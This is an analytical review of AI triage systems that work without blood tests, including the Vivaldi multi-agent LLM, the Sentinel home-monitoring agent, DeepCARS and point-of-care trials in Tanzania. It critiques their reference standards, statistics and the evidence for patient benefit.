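Gabrielli and colleagues introduce Vivaldi with the example of an older patient who has breathlessness and chest pressure. They give no readings. If the heart rate were 96, the blood pressure 148/88, the respiratory rate 22 and the oxygen saturation 95%, the triage agent's code would calculate a shock index of 0.65 and a mean arterial pressure of 108 mmHg, both unremarkable. The respiratory rate would add one qSOFA point.

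In the first round, the doctor agent might list a heart attack, a pulmonary embolism, heart failure and pneumonia, and choose ESI level 2. The consultant agent might add a tear in the aorta and ask for a graph that could provide evidence for or against it. The doctor agent then sends tasks to the coder, such as plotting mean arterial pressure over the last 90 minutes and marking any period below 65 mmHg. When the graphs come back, the doctor agent rates each from 1 to 10, keeps the best three and decides whether the evidence is enough.

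If the doctor agent rates the evidence as insufficient, another round begins with the new results. The second round might compare heart rate with oxygen saturation, and the third might measure how much the blood pressure varied. After three rounds, the synthesizer writes the note even if that rating hasn't changed.

None of these graphs could show whether the heart muscle was injured. All were calculated from the same readings, and by the data-processing inequality, calculation cannot add information about the heart that the readings lack. The diagnosis was therefore still open after the third round, and the patient needed an ECG and a troponin test. The triage decision could be made in the first round because the complaint alone was enough for ESI level 2.

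### Instructions that push for an answer

Gabrielli and colleagues nevertheless make a comprehensive diagnosis the doctor agent's primary goal. They tell it to explore the vital signs "until all ambiguity is resolved", but also that it cannot order tests such as lactate, troponin or blood gases. For the patient with chest pressure, the agent cannot resolve all ambiguity without ordering a prohibited test.

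The rule for stopping early adds to the pressure. The doctor agent may close the case if "further testing is impossible (no labs available)", it has tried the most useful analyses of the vital signs, and the evidence is conclusive. Laboratory tests are never available, so the first condition does not help separate clear cases from unclear ones. The rule also has no option for an inconclusive case that only a blood test could settle. The agent can then either keep calculating until the rounds run out or call the evidence conclusive. The models that Watanabe and colleagues tested often assumed a missing value to reach an answer, and this rule could encourage the same mistake.

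The consultant agent has a similar restriction. It must request graphs to support its criticisms and may not request blood tests. It can name a heart attack as a possibility but cannot add the blood test for one to the task list.

Repeated analysis also creates false leads. If a healthy person had a 5% chance of an abnormal result on each of 20 independent calculations, the chance of at least one abnormal result would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Calculations on the same readings overlap, so the real figure would probably be lower. But the doctor agent is instructed to discard normal graphs unless they rule out a major concern, which makes a chance abnormality more likely to reach the final note.

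As safeguards, the doctor agent must consider in every round which key data are missing, and the synthesizer must avoid words such as "confirms" and "rules out" unless it has definitive evidence. A good note could therefore include a warning that a heart attack remains possible. But cautious wording does not change the ESI level, and the published instructions do not tell the doctor agent to choose a more urgent level when a decisive test is missing. Gabrielli and colleagues do not report how often the notes named a missing test, so the effect of these instructions is unknown.

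### Vivaldi's results

Gabrielli and colleagues ran Vivaldi with five models and compared each run with a single prompt to the same model. They classed Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. The others were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and MedGemma 27B, a smaller model trained for medicine. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one score, with a maximum of 100.

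| Measure | Thinking models, single prompt | Thinking models, agents | Other models, single prompt | Other models, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESI level (F1) | 61.0 | 64.6 | 40.7 | 65.4 |
| qSOFA (F1) | 63.6 | 100 | 48.1 | 100 |
| Mean arterial pressure (average error, mmHg) | 11.8 | 0.0 | 9.7 | 0.0 |
| Shock index (average error) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Pain score (average error, points) | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
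| Length of stay (average error, hours) | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The exact indices are useful, even though ordinary code calculated them, because an error of 10 mmHg could make a dangerous mean arterial pressure of 60 mmHg look like an acceptable 70.

The agents' perfect score on qSOFA is less impressive because they had no measurement of mental state. The reference answers presumably left it out or assumed it was normal. A confused patient with one other point would then count as negative, and the evaluation would mark that answer as correct.

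The improvement in ESI levels may not come from teamwork either. The doctor agent's instructions briefly define all five levels, while the published single prompt does not. The agents also used 13 to 38 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Tran and Kiela found that single agents usually matched or beat teams when both had the same limit on reasoning. A fair test would therefore give the single prompt the same definitions, calculator and token limit as the agents.

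The single prompts identified none of the level 1 patients, placing 80% at level 2 and 20% at level 3. The agents identified 30% and under-triaged the other 70%. Gabrielli and colleagues do not report how many level 1 patients there were, so the 30% could be as few as three patients out of ten.

When preparing the data, the researchers discarded heart rates below 30, oxygen saturations below 70% and systolic pressures below 50 mmHg as implausible, which may have made these patients harder to recognise. Such readings often come from a loose sensor, but they can also be genuine in someone close to death.

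Speed is also a problem at level 1. Vivaldi took an average of 478 seconds with GPT-5.2, largely because the coder kept writing symbols such as ≤ that Python does not accept, and about 190 seconds with Gemini 3 Pro. Staff would have to recognise and treat a patient who cannot breathe long before either version finished.

### What the experts could judge

Six clinical experts, mainly from emergency and internal medicine, provided 109 reviews of the explanations. Using the agents lowered the relevance score from 95.5 to 81.0 out of 100 for the thinking models but raised it from 87.0 to 97.4 for the other models. Gabrielli and colleagues suggest that a fixed team structure helps weaker models but interferes with models that already reason well.

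The number of reviews is small for such a conclusion. The published scores are consistent with 7 to 13 reviews for each combination of model and method, so the fall in relevance for the thinking models comes from comparing 22 reviews of one method with 21 of the other. The margin of error is about ±14 points, nearly as large as the fall.

The experts saw the triage information, vital signs, graphs and explanation for each case. They could judge from these whether the explanation was plausible, but not whether the diagnosis was correct. Gabrielli and colleagues did not score the accuracy of the diagnoses, even though diagnosis was the doctor agent's primary goal.

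### Patients and triage labels

The cases came from a public collection of emergency visits to one academic medical center, *Multimodal Clinical Monitoring in the Emergency Department (MC-MED)* (Kansal, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Gabrielli and colleagues used only visits with at least 30 vital-sign samples within 24 hours. Staff monitor patients this closely when they are already worried about them or when the visit is long. A patient who looked well, had two sets of readings and went home would be excluded, but hidden illness matters most in such patients for a system without blood tests. The results are also of little use for judging the first few minutes of a visit, when 30 samples do not yet exist.

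The reference standard also has a timing problem, because a nurse normally assigns the ESI level on arrival, but the agents could see readings from later in the visit. If a level 3 patient deteriorated after an hour, an agent that answered level 2 because of the later readings would be marked wrong.

The triage levels nurses assign also contain many errors. *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments* (2023) used later information in patients' records to judge whether the original level was right. Across more than 5 million visits to 21 hospitals, nurses over-triaged 28.9% of patients and under-triaged 3.3%, according to Relias Media's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*. An F1 of about 65 against such labels therefore reflects both the agents' mistakes and the nurses'.

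### What blood results would have added

Gabrielli and colleagues did not test whether Vivaldi would do better with laboratory results, although MC-MED contains them. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, made that comparison with conventional prediction models, using 78,475 MC-MED visits and 100,000 from the Boston database that Sebastian and colleagues sampled. Without blood tests, the models used vital signs, age, sex, earlier visits, means of arrival and the nurse's ESI level. The table shows the AUROC three hours after arrival.

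| Outcome | Data | Without blood tests | With blood tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care or death | MC-MED | 0.868 | 0.885 |
| Intensive care or death | Boston | 0.888 | 0.903 |
| Admission to hospital | MC-MED | 0.767 | 0.802 |
| Admission to hospital | Boston | 0.768 | 0.805 |

This is far better evidence than Sebastian and colleagues' study of 64 patients. It supports the view that vital signs and basic triage information provide most of what a model needs to predict general deterioration, although these averages could still hide a large loss for a single disease.

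Some of the gain from test results came from knowing that a doctor had ordered tests. In MC-MED, telling the model only whether results existed raised the AUROC for admission from 0.767 to 0.773. Giving it the results without that indicator raised the AUROC to 0.793.

Adding blood test results also made the model miss more admissions among patients who had not been tested. Without laboratory data, flagging the 20% of MC-MED visits with the highest predicted risk of admission caught 18.8% of the untested patients who were later admitted. With laboratory data, it caught only 4.2% of them, because tested patients ranked above them. Using separate cut-offs for tested and untested patients restored the figure to 18.7%. A service that has blood results for only some patients would need a similar correction.

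### How Sentinel works

Sentinel receives a single new reading from a home blood pressure cuff, pulse oximeter or scale. It does not measure respiratory rate or temperature, so it starts with less than a full set of vital signs. AnsibleHealth, a US company that monitors people with chronic diseases, developed it partly in response to heart-failure telemonitoring trials in which staff received too many alerts.

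The agent uses Claude Opus 4.6 and has 21 tools, most of which search the patient's medical record. It decides which tools to use and then chooses one of four levels:

- Emergency: contact the patient within 60 minutes.
- Urgent: contact the patient within 24 hours.
- Monitor: review the reading within 14 days.
- Not an issue: do nothing.

Kim and colleagues tested the agent on 500 past readings from 340 patients, whose average age was 70. For every reading, it looked up the patient's demographics, diagnoses, medicines, past care and earlier vital signs. It made about ten tool calls, took a median of 94.5 seconds and cost 34 cents per reading.

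Three of six clinicians rated each reading, and the level chosen by the majority was the reference standard. Kim and colleagues excluded the 33 readings on which all three clinicians disagreed and scored the remaining 467.

Sentinel found 23 of the 24 emergencies, but 24 cases are too few to rule out a much higher miss rate in wider use. It flagged 92 of the 104 readings that the clinicians considered emergency or urgent, a sensitivity of 88.5%. It left 311 of the other 363 readings unflagged, a specificity of 85.7%. It was less good at telling the levels apart. It rated only 45 of the 80 urgent readings as urgent, and only 23 of the 56 readings it called emergencies were emergencies by the clinicians' vote.

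All the authors, including the six clinicians who voted, list AnsibleHealth as an affiliation. The company paid for the study, and its founder and chief executive is an author. Nobody outside the company has checked the results against other patients.

### Sentinel and simple rules

Kim and colleagues also applied two sets of rules to the same readings. The fixed rules flagged values beyond set limits, such as a systolic pressure above 140 mmHg. The adaptive rules compared each reading with the patient's own average over 30 days. Under these rules, a reading was urgent if it was more than three standard deviations from that average, and an emergency if it was more than four.

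| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 88.5% | 85.7% | 12 | 52 |
| Fixed rules | 98.1% | 59.2% | 2 | 148 |
| Adaptive rules | 18.3% | 93.9% | 85 | 22 |

The adaptive rules failed because many of these patients have abnormal readings every day. If someone's blood pressure is always dangerously high, another dangerous reading is close to their average.

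Choosing between Sentinel and the fixed rules is harder. Sentinel avoids 96 false alarms but misses ten more readings that needed action. If a missed reading does more than 9.6 times as much harm as a false alarm, the fixed rules are better by this count. The calculation leaves out two points in Sentinel's favour. Staff who receive too many alarms may start to ignore them, and Sentinel's list of urgent alerts is much shorter, with 23 of the 24 emergencies among 56 alerts, while the fixed rules put all 24 among 250.

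### The review of over-triage

Sentinel rated 105 readings as more serious than the clinicians did, and 38 as less serious. Kim and colleagues asked two physicians to review the 17 cases in which Sentinel's rating was at least two levels above the clinicians' vote. After discussion, the physicians chose Sentinel's level or a higher one in 11 cases, and a level between Sentinel's and the clinicians' in the other six.

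The physicians still thought Sentinel's level was too high in six of the 17 cases, so Kim and colleagues are too generous in concluding that none was true over-triage. The physicians had also read the agent's reasoning before they decided, which could have persuaded them. No physician reviewed the remaining 88 cases. Two language models, one of them the model behind Sentinel, only described common patterns in those cases.

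The review also left out the 38 readings that Sentinel had rated too low and the much larger group that both Sentinel and the clinicians had rated harmless. The second opinions could therefore improve Sentinel's results but could not uncover additional misses.

In another analysis, Kim and colleagues compared Sentinel and each clinician with the shared opinion of the other two clinicians who had rated the same reading. Sentinel identified 39 of 40 emergencies, and the clinicians identified 24. The same reading can appear up to three times in these totals, so there were fewer than 40 separate emergencies. Each clinician's median time per reading was only 7 to 28 seconds, and they might have been more thorough with their own patients.

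### What a medical record adds

In one of Sentinel's best cases, a weight reading of 72.05 kg was significant only in light of the patient's record. She was 87, took drugs to remove excess fluid and had left hospital the day before. Her usual weight was 66.75 to 68.8 kg, so she had gained at least 3 kg in about two days. The clinicians had voted that the reading was not an issue. Sentinel called it urgent because the gain suggested that she was retaining fluid, and one of the two reviewing physicians thought it was an emergency.

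Like Vivaldi, Sentinel therefore works with at least some triage information. The two systems differ in what they can find out.

| Information | Vivaldi | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation | Many readings from one visit | Home readings over weeks or months |
| Respiratory rate and temperature | Yes | Not from the home devices |
| Weight | No | Yes |
| Current complaint | Yes | Only if notes or calls mention it |
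| History and medicines | A list | A searchable record |
| Past blood results | Not supplied | Possibly, in notes and summaries |
| New blood tests | No | No |

Past blood results could help an agent recognise what is normal for a patient, but Kim and colleagues do not list them among the available data. The get_observations tool might return them, because record systems often store laboratory results as "observations", but the agent used it for only one of the 500 readings. The agent read clinical notes for 54% of readings and summaries from other healthcare providers for 29%, and either could mention a blood result. Some diagnoses also give indirect evidence of blood results, such as the stage of chronic kidney disease, which doctors determine partly from creatinine.

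Another of Sentinel's cases shows the limits of old test results. An 82-year-old woman with advanced kidney disease had a blood pressure of 172/117 and a heart rate of 59, down from 111 at her previous reading. Sentinel called this an emergency, and both reviewing physicians agreed. It suggested a new medicine, a fault in the heart's electrical system or raised pressure in the skull as possible causes of the slow pulse. High potassium is another possible cause in someone whose kidneys are failing, and it needs different treatment. Her record could show that she was at risk of high potassium, but finding her level that day would have required a new blood test.

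### Diseases hidden from both the agent and the clinicians

The clinicians who rated Sentinel's readings saw the same kinds of information as the agent: 30 days of vital signs, diagnoses, hospital stays, notes and summaries of calls. If two patients looked identical in this information but one had dangerously high potassium, the clinicians would have had no basis for rating them differently. An agent that gave both patients that same rating would agree with the clinicians' vote in both cases.

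The study measures how often the agent's answer matches the clinicians' vote when both have the same information. It does not compare either one with the true state of the disease, so the two can match perfectly while both are wrong.

Suppose clinicians rate the readings of 200 out of 1,000 patients as needing action, and an agent flags the same 200. Measured against the clinicians' ratings, its sensitivity and specificity are both 100%. If 20 of the 1,000 patients have an urgent condition that leaves no trace in the readings or the record, on average four of them will be among the 200 flagged and 16 among the other 800. The agent and the clinicians both miss those 16 patients, but the study reports no misses.

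Adding more clinicians would not solve this, because a larger panel would still lack the potassium result. It would only reduce the effect of random differences in judgement, which were considerable here. All three clinicians agreed on only 42.8% of readings, and when they rated the same reading again, they matched their earlier answer about three-quarters of the time. Sentinel gave the same answer in all five runs for 83 of 100 readings, but this consistency is no better as evidence, because it could repeat the same mistake five times.

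Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can lose marks for being more thorough than the clinicians, which they call a "reference standard paradox". They argue that the agent's true rate of over-triage is probably lower than the measured rate. The same uncertainty applies to missed illness, where the true rate may be higher than the measured one.

Goodacre and colleagues' study of NEWS2 was better designed to find cases that vital signs miss, because its reviewers used hospital records. NEWS2 missed four patients with potassium disorders, and reviewers voting from the vital signs alone would probably have counted them as correctly reassured.

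Kim and colleagues argue that following up individual home readings is impractical in a retrospective study. But Sentinel's tools already retrieve hospital stays, so researchers could check how many patients went to hospital or died in the weeks after a reading. The most informative group would be patients whom both the agent and the clinicians judged to be well. This check would provide evidence that a vote cannot, although it would miss illnesses that resolved without treatment and include some that began after the reading.

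### Scoring agents on later events

In *TIR-EC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used MC-MED data on emergency patients for this kind of test. They gave language-model agents each patient's complaint and initial vital signs, plus tools to look up further readings, laboratory results and scan reports, then scored the agents' predictions against what happened to the patient.

One task was to predict whether a stable patient would deteriorate within the next one to two hours. Hu and colleagues compared general models with the decision-tree method XGBoost and with TIR-EC, a small language model they had trained on these records.

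| System | Sensitivity | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 41.7% | 27.9% | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.9% | 83.3% | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 45.0% | 0.71 |
| TIR-EC | 52.8% | 30.6% | 0.70 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked patients by risk slightly better than XGBoost did, but they gave few patients a high enough probability to trigger a warning. The percentages are consistent with GPT-5.6 Sol catching five of only 36 cases of deterioration in the test, so the differences in AUROC are uncertain.

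The general models did much better at predicting hospital admission. GPT-5.6 Sol had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for XGBoost. An agent can therefore be good at predicting who needs admission but still give too little warning of an imminent decline. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a language model described borderline vital signs as showing no immediate instability, while tree models correctly classified the same values as high-risk.

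Hu and colleagues defined deterioration by vital signs alone, as a heart rate above 110, a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg or an oxygen saturation below 90%. A patient whose potassium rose to a dangerous level while all three stayed within those limits would count as stable. Admission is less dependent on vital signs, because the doctors who decide on it have usually seen the blood results.

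## Trials and use in patients

An accurate prediction helps a patient only if someone acts on it and the action works. Trials can test this by comparing patients' outcomes under different kinds of care. The trial most relevant to care without blood tests took place in children's clinics in Tanzania. Other studies cover home monitoring, hospital wards and emergency departments.

### Blood tests for children with fever

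*A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests* (Keitel, Kagoro and colleagues, 2017) compared two algorithms that guide a clinician through a consultation on an Android device. The control algorithm, ALMANACH, relies mainly on symptoms and clinical signs. The other, e-POCT, adds point-of-care tests, which staff can do in the clinic without a laboratory. Every child in the e-POCT group had a haemoglobin test and a pulse oximeter reading. Some also had tests for glucose, C-reactive protein (CRP) and procalcitonin, another protein that tends to rise in bacterial infections.

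The researchers randomised 3,192 children aged 2 to 59 months at nine outpatient clinics in Dar es Salaam. All had a temperature of at least 37.5°C and had been ill for a week or less. Clinicians swapped algorithms every two weeks so that differences in their skill would affect both groups. A child counted as a clinical failure if they developed severe symptoms within the week, had signs of pneumonia or dehydration on day 3, or were still ill on day 7.

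| Outcome | e-POCT (1,586 children) | ALMANACH (1,583 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical failure by day 7 | 37 (2.3%) | 65 (4.1%) |
| Antibiotics at the first visit | 182 (11.5%) | 470 (29.7%) |
| Hospital referral at the first visit | 104 (6.6%) | 46 (2.9%) |
| Later hospital admission or death by day 30 | 10 (0.6%) | 24 (1.5%) |

The children in the e-POCT group did better with far fewer antibiotics. Keitel and colleagues designed the trial to show only that e-POCT was not worse by more than three percentage points, and they had not planned the analysis that found it superior. The clinicians also knew which algorithm they were using. About a third of the failures (33 of 102) were a cough with fast or laboured breathing by day 3, which the researchers accept may be the normal course of a viral infection.

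### What the blood tests contributed

The difference in clinical failure cannot be attributed to blood tests alone, because the control group also had some. Every child in the trial had a malaria test, and ALMANACH also called for urine tests and a typhoid test in some children. e-POCT also differed in that it used the oximeter to measure oxygen saturation and heart rate, adjusted its breathing-rate limits for age and temperature, and identified malnutrition from weight and arm circumference.

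e-POCT classified 103 children as severely ill and ALMANACH classified 55. For severe malnutrition alone, the figures were 55 and 1, although about 50 children in each group met the measurement criteria. Most of the extra referrals under e-POCT therefore came from identifying malnutrition with a weighing scale and a tape measure.

The best evidence for a blood test concerns severe anaemia. Haemoglobin testing found 20 cases in the e-POCT group. Clinicians in the control group, who used ALMANACH, looked for pale palms and diagnosed severe anaemia in five children, only one of whom had low haemoglobin. Since the trial was randomised, the control group probably also contained about 20 children with severe anaemia, and the clinicians missed nearly all of them.

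CRP probably explains much of the reduction in antibiotics. In the e-POCT group, 439 children had a cough with fast breathing, but only ten of them had a CRP high enough to indicate antibiotics for a bacterial chest infection. If clinicians had given antibiotics to all 439, up to 39% of the e-POCT group would have received them instead of 11.5%.

Giving clinicians a test result without instructions seems to reduce antibiotic use much less. Keitel and colleagues cite a Vietnamese trial in which clinicians received CRP results but no guidance on using them. Antibiotic use was 68%, compared with 74% without the test. Instructions can reduce antibiotic use substantially even with few tests. *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children* describes an earlier Tanzanian study in which 15.4% of children managed with ALMANACH received antibiotics, compared with 84.3% under standard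 care. More of the ALMANACH group had also recovered by day 7 (97.3% against 92.0%).

Later trials tested a successor, ePOCT+, against usual care. *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* reports on 44,306 Tanzanian children under 15. Those at clinics with ePOCT+ were nearly three times less likely to receive antibiotics, and clinical failure did not increase. Similar algorithms in Nigeria, Afghanistan, Burkina Faso and South Africa had smaller effects or none, according to the paper partly because they were narrower in scope and lacked tests such as CRP. *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* describes a non-randomised study of ePOCT+ in 32 Rwandan health centres. In both studies, clinics received the tests and the algorithm together, so neither study can separate their effects.

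### Oximeters without better access to hospital

The largest of these trials added a vital sign, oxygen saturation, rather than a blood test. In *Effectiveness of introducing pulse oximetry and clinical decision support algorithms*, Beynon, Mhalu and colleagues (2025) randomised 172 primary care facilities in India and Tanzania and enrolled 157,677 sick children under five. Some facilities received pulse oximeters, some in Tanzania received oximeters and a decision algorithm, and the rest provided usual care. The researchers expected fewer severe complications, defined as death, delayed admission to hospital or admission without a referral.

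Complications occurred in 77 of 54,318 children aged 2 to 59 months in the control group and 143 of 56,968 in the oximeter group, an adjusted increase of 0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.0 to 0.2).

What happened after a low reading explains much of the result. The guidance called for urgent referral when oxygen saturation was below 90%. The table covers the children aged 2 to 59 months with such a reading, and its last three rows count only those staff referred.

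| Step | Oximeter only | Oximeter and algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation below 90% | 170 | 93 |
| Staff referred the child urgently | 30 | 46 |
| The child went to hospital | 9 | 9 |
| The hospital admitted the child | 4 | 8 |
| Records show oxygen treatment | 1 | 0 |

The algorithm made referral more likely, but few families reached a hospital whether or not it was used. Beynon and colleagues point to the cost of travel and admission and to doubts about the quality of hospital care. In the e-POCT trial, by contrast, a field worker escorted every referred child to the nearest referral hospital.

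Normal readings also did not rule out severe complications. In the oximeter-only group, 5.3% of children with a saturation below 90% had a severe complication, compared with 0.3% of those at 94% or above. But because so many children had normal readings, they accounted for 99 of the 124 complications among children with a recorded saturation. Beynon and colleagues suggest that normal readings may have falsely reassured some staff about children with other signs of severe illness, although the small increase in complications could also reflect differences in how the facilities recorded referrals.

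### Home monitoring in heart failure

In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly and fluid can build up in the lungs and legs. Weight and vital signs may change before a patient needs hospital care, so researchers have long hoped that daily readings from home would prevent admissions. But *Non-Invasive Telemonitoring in Heart Failure*, a review of 32 randomised trials with 13,294 patients, found inconsistent effects on deaths and on readmissions for heart failure.

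The arrangements varied considerably across four trials. *Current Research and New Perspectives of Telemedicine in Chronic Heart Failure* covers Tele-HF, BEAT-HF and TIM-HF2, and *Remote Monitoring in Chronic Heart Failure Patients* gives results for the first TIM-HF trial.

| Trial | Data from home | Who responded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tele-HF | Symptoms and weight, through an automated telephone system | The patient's own clinicians | No benefit |
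| BEAT-HF | Weight, blood pressure, heart rate and symptoms | Nurses at a call centre, who phoned patients and their doctors | No benefit |
| TIM-HF | Weight, blood pressure and ECG | Physicians and nurses, day and night | No effect on deaths (odds ratio 0.99, 95% CI 0.65–1.48) |
| TIM-HF2 | Weight, blood pressure, heart rate, oxygen saturation, ECG and self-rated well-being | Physicians and nurses, day and night | Fewer deaths (hazard ratio 0.70, 95% CI 0.50–0.96) |

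TIM-HF2 randomised 1,571 German patients to monitoring or usual care and followed them for a year. Monitored patients died at 70% of the rate of patients under usual care (hazard ratio 0.70). The confidence interval for the reduction was 4% to 50%.

TIM-HF2 also used a simple form of automated triage. According to *Artificial intelligence based real-time prediction of imminent heart failure hospitalisation in patients*, fixed rules set the order in which physicians and nurses reviewed patients' readings, but they reviewed all of them. Patients in both groups still gave blood samples at quarterly visits, and the staff could send anyone to hospital for more tests.

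### What a response adds to the readings

A patient whose weight rises by 2 kg in three days and whose heart rate is 95 may be retaining fluid, but may also have eaten a few salty meals or missed tablets. A doctor who phones the same day can ask about breathlessness and medicines, which the readings don't cover. The doctor can then increase the dose of the drug that removes fluid, arrange a blood test for potassium and kidney function, or call an ambulance. If the alert waits in an inbox until Monday, the patient goes without this care until then.

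*Digital Medicine in the Management of Heart Failure* credits the success of TIM-HF2 to constant staffing, a response plan and rapid changes to treatment. The benefit also seems to have depended on the service continuing, since *A Cross-Sectoral Telemedicine Network (sekTOR-HF) for Patients with Heart Failure* reports that it was no longer detectable a year after monitoring stopped. The sekTOR-HF programme, which also lasted 12 months, did not reduce deaths over 33 months.

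Response capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure* describes the same round-the-clock centre in both TIM-HF trials. Poor use of the equipment probably does not explain the first trial's result either, since 81% of its monitored patients sent at least 70% of their daily readings. In BEAT-HF, adherence to monitoring was only 51.7%.

However, the patients in TIM-HF2 had all been in hospital for heart failure within the past year, while the first trial accepted anyone with an admission in the past two years. Recently discharged patients are more likely to deteriorate, which gives a monitoring service more chances to help. The two results may not conflict, because the first trial had only 710 patients and its confidence interval includes a reduction as large as the one in TIM-HF2.

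### Ward alarms from vital signs

DeepCARS, a neural network from the South Korean company VUNO, estimates the risk that a ward patient's heart will stop within 24 hours. It uses heart rate, respiratory rate, blood pressure, temperature, age and the time of each measurement, but not oxygen saturation or blood tests.

In *Prospective, multicenter validation of the deep learning-based cardiac arrest risk management system* (2023), Cho, Kim and colleagues ran the system, DeepCARS, for three months in four South Korean hospitals with 55,083 patients. They counted a prediction as correct if the patient had a cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. DeepCARS had an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.767 for the early warning score NEWS and 0.756 for MEWS. Fifteen hours before the arrest or transfer, DeepCARS had identified 38.7% of these patients and NEWS had identified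 26.5%.

The difference in the number of alarms may matter more to ward staff. At cut-offs with equal sensitivity, DeepCARS raised 31% as many alarms as NEWS and 53% as many as MEWS. The hospitals' rapid response teams, which treat patients who deteriorate on a ward, took action after 21.6% of DeepCARS alarms and 10.3% of NEWS alarms.

The teams saw the alarms during the study, so their responses could affect these figures. If a team moved a patient to intensive care because of an alarm, the transfer made the alarm count as correct. Successful treatment could also make a correct alarm look false, as it could when the Royal College of Physicians developed NEWS.

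DeepCARS may also learn from when nurses take measurements. Cho and colleagues explain that this timing reflects how closely staff are monitoring a patient, which can indicate how ill the patient is. This is another case of informative missingness. The model might do worse with a wearable device that takes readings every few minutes whether or not staff are worried.

### Did the ward alarms save lives?

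*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepCARS for a year at one of the same hospitals. Of 35,627 admissions, 2,906 triggered an alert. Staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 1,409 of these, but not in the other 1,497. In the first group, 15 patients (1.06%) had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 31 (2.07%) in the second. Deaths in hospital were also less common in the first group (1.70% compared with 2.74%).

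This is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Both groups had an alert, and the study compares patients who got a response with patients who did not, so it cannot show what would have happened without DeepCARS. The rapid response team worked only on weekdays from 07:00 to 18:00, and many patients who got no response had arrived outside those hours, when fewer staff were available. The group without a response was also older and had worse vital signs on admission. The researchers adjusted for age and admission NEWS but had no data on patients' other illnesses.

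Timing creates another bias. A patient whose heart stopped two hours after an alert, before anyone had responded, would apparently be counted in the no-response group. Early cardiac arrests would then raise that group's rate even if responding made no difference. Some of the authors work for VUNO, and the researchers registered the study almost a year after it ended.

At this cut-off, DeepCARS flagged 8% of admissions, but 24 of the 70 cardiac arrests on the wards happened in patients it never flagged. Patients who received a response to an alert did better for most types of deterioration, but not for metabolic acidosis, a build-up of acid that doctors confirm with a blood test. The numbers are too small to show whether the missing blood results were the reason.

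Other hospitals' experience also suggests that how staff respond to alerts matters. Park and colleagues cite a study in which automated NEWS alerts did not reduce mortality, and they attribute this to excessive alerts. In another study, deaths fell when remote nurses reviewed the alerts first, but the hospitals had reorganised their teams at the same time. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours*, which evaluates an intensive care version of DeepCARS, reports that algorithms in clinical use have needed alerts suppressed or cut-offs changed before staff would tolerate them.

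A stepped-wedge trial now under way should give a better answer. Hospitals in the trial start using DeepCARS at different, randomly chosen times, so researchers can compare hospitals that have it with those that don't yet.

### AI-supported triage in emergency departments

Taylor and colleagues introduced a triage system at three US emergency departments between May 2021 and April 2023. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) list its inputs in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*: age, sex, means of arrival, the main complaint, active medical problems, heart rate, respiratory rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and systolic pressure. This triage information includes no new blood results. The system predicts the risk of critical illness, emergency surgery and hospital admission, then recommends a level from 1 to 5. The nurse sees the recommendation with a short explanation and makes the final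 decision.

Levin and colleagues compared the 180 days before and after each department introduced the system. The share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The median visit became 19 minutes shorter, and the researchers attribute about 16 of those minutes to the system. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits.

These results concern efficiency. The number of patients at levels 1 and 2 stayed almost the same (22,769 before and 22,721 after) although more people came. That could mean the nurses had become better at recognising patients who could safely wait, or that they had under-triaged some who could not. Finding out would require data on how many patients at levels 4 and 5 later needed intensive care or emergency surgery. A before-and-after comparison also can't fully rule out the effects of other changes in the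 departments over those two years. Several authors work for Danaher, a diagnostics company, or for Radiometer.

Patients assessed by this system, unlike those using a home monitor, are already in a building where doctors can order any blood test. If the system assigns level 4 to a patient with a hidden potassium disorder, the patient may wait longer or go to a fast-track area, but a clinician will still see them.

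Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, randomised 18,000 adults equally to an AI-supported system from Infermedica, the Emergency Severity Index or the Manchester Triage System, another widely used scale. The study reported 61% lower odds of dying in the emergency department with the AI-supported system than with the Manchester system (odds ratio 0.39, 95% CI 0.32–0.47).

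That result is hard to believe. With 6,000 patients in each group, a confidence interval that narrow would require about 150 deaths in the AI group and 375 in the Manchester group. More than 6% of the Manchester patients would have died before leaving the department, which is many times the usual rate. It is also unclear how changing only the order in which patients are seen could prevent most of those deaths. Other researchers would need to repeat the study before a hospital relied on its result.

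Reviews have found little other evidence about outcomes. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (2025) included only six studies, which were observational or described a system's development. A meta-analysis by Ashour and El-Banna (2026) included 27 studies of triage at first contact, when staff rarely have new blood results. Four of these tested predictions of critical illness or deterioration in adults, with a pooled AUROC of 0.874. Because results varied between studies, the AUROC in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.92.

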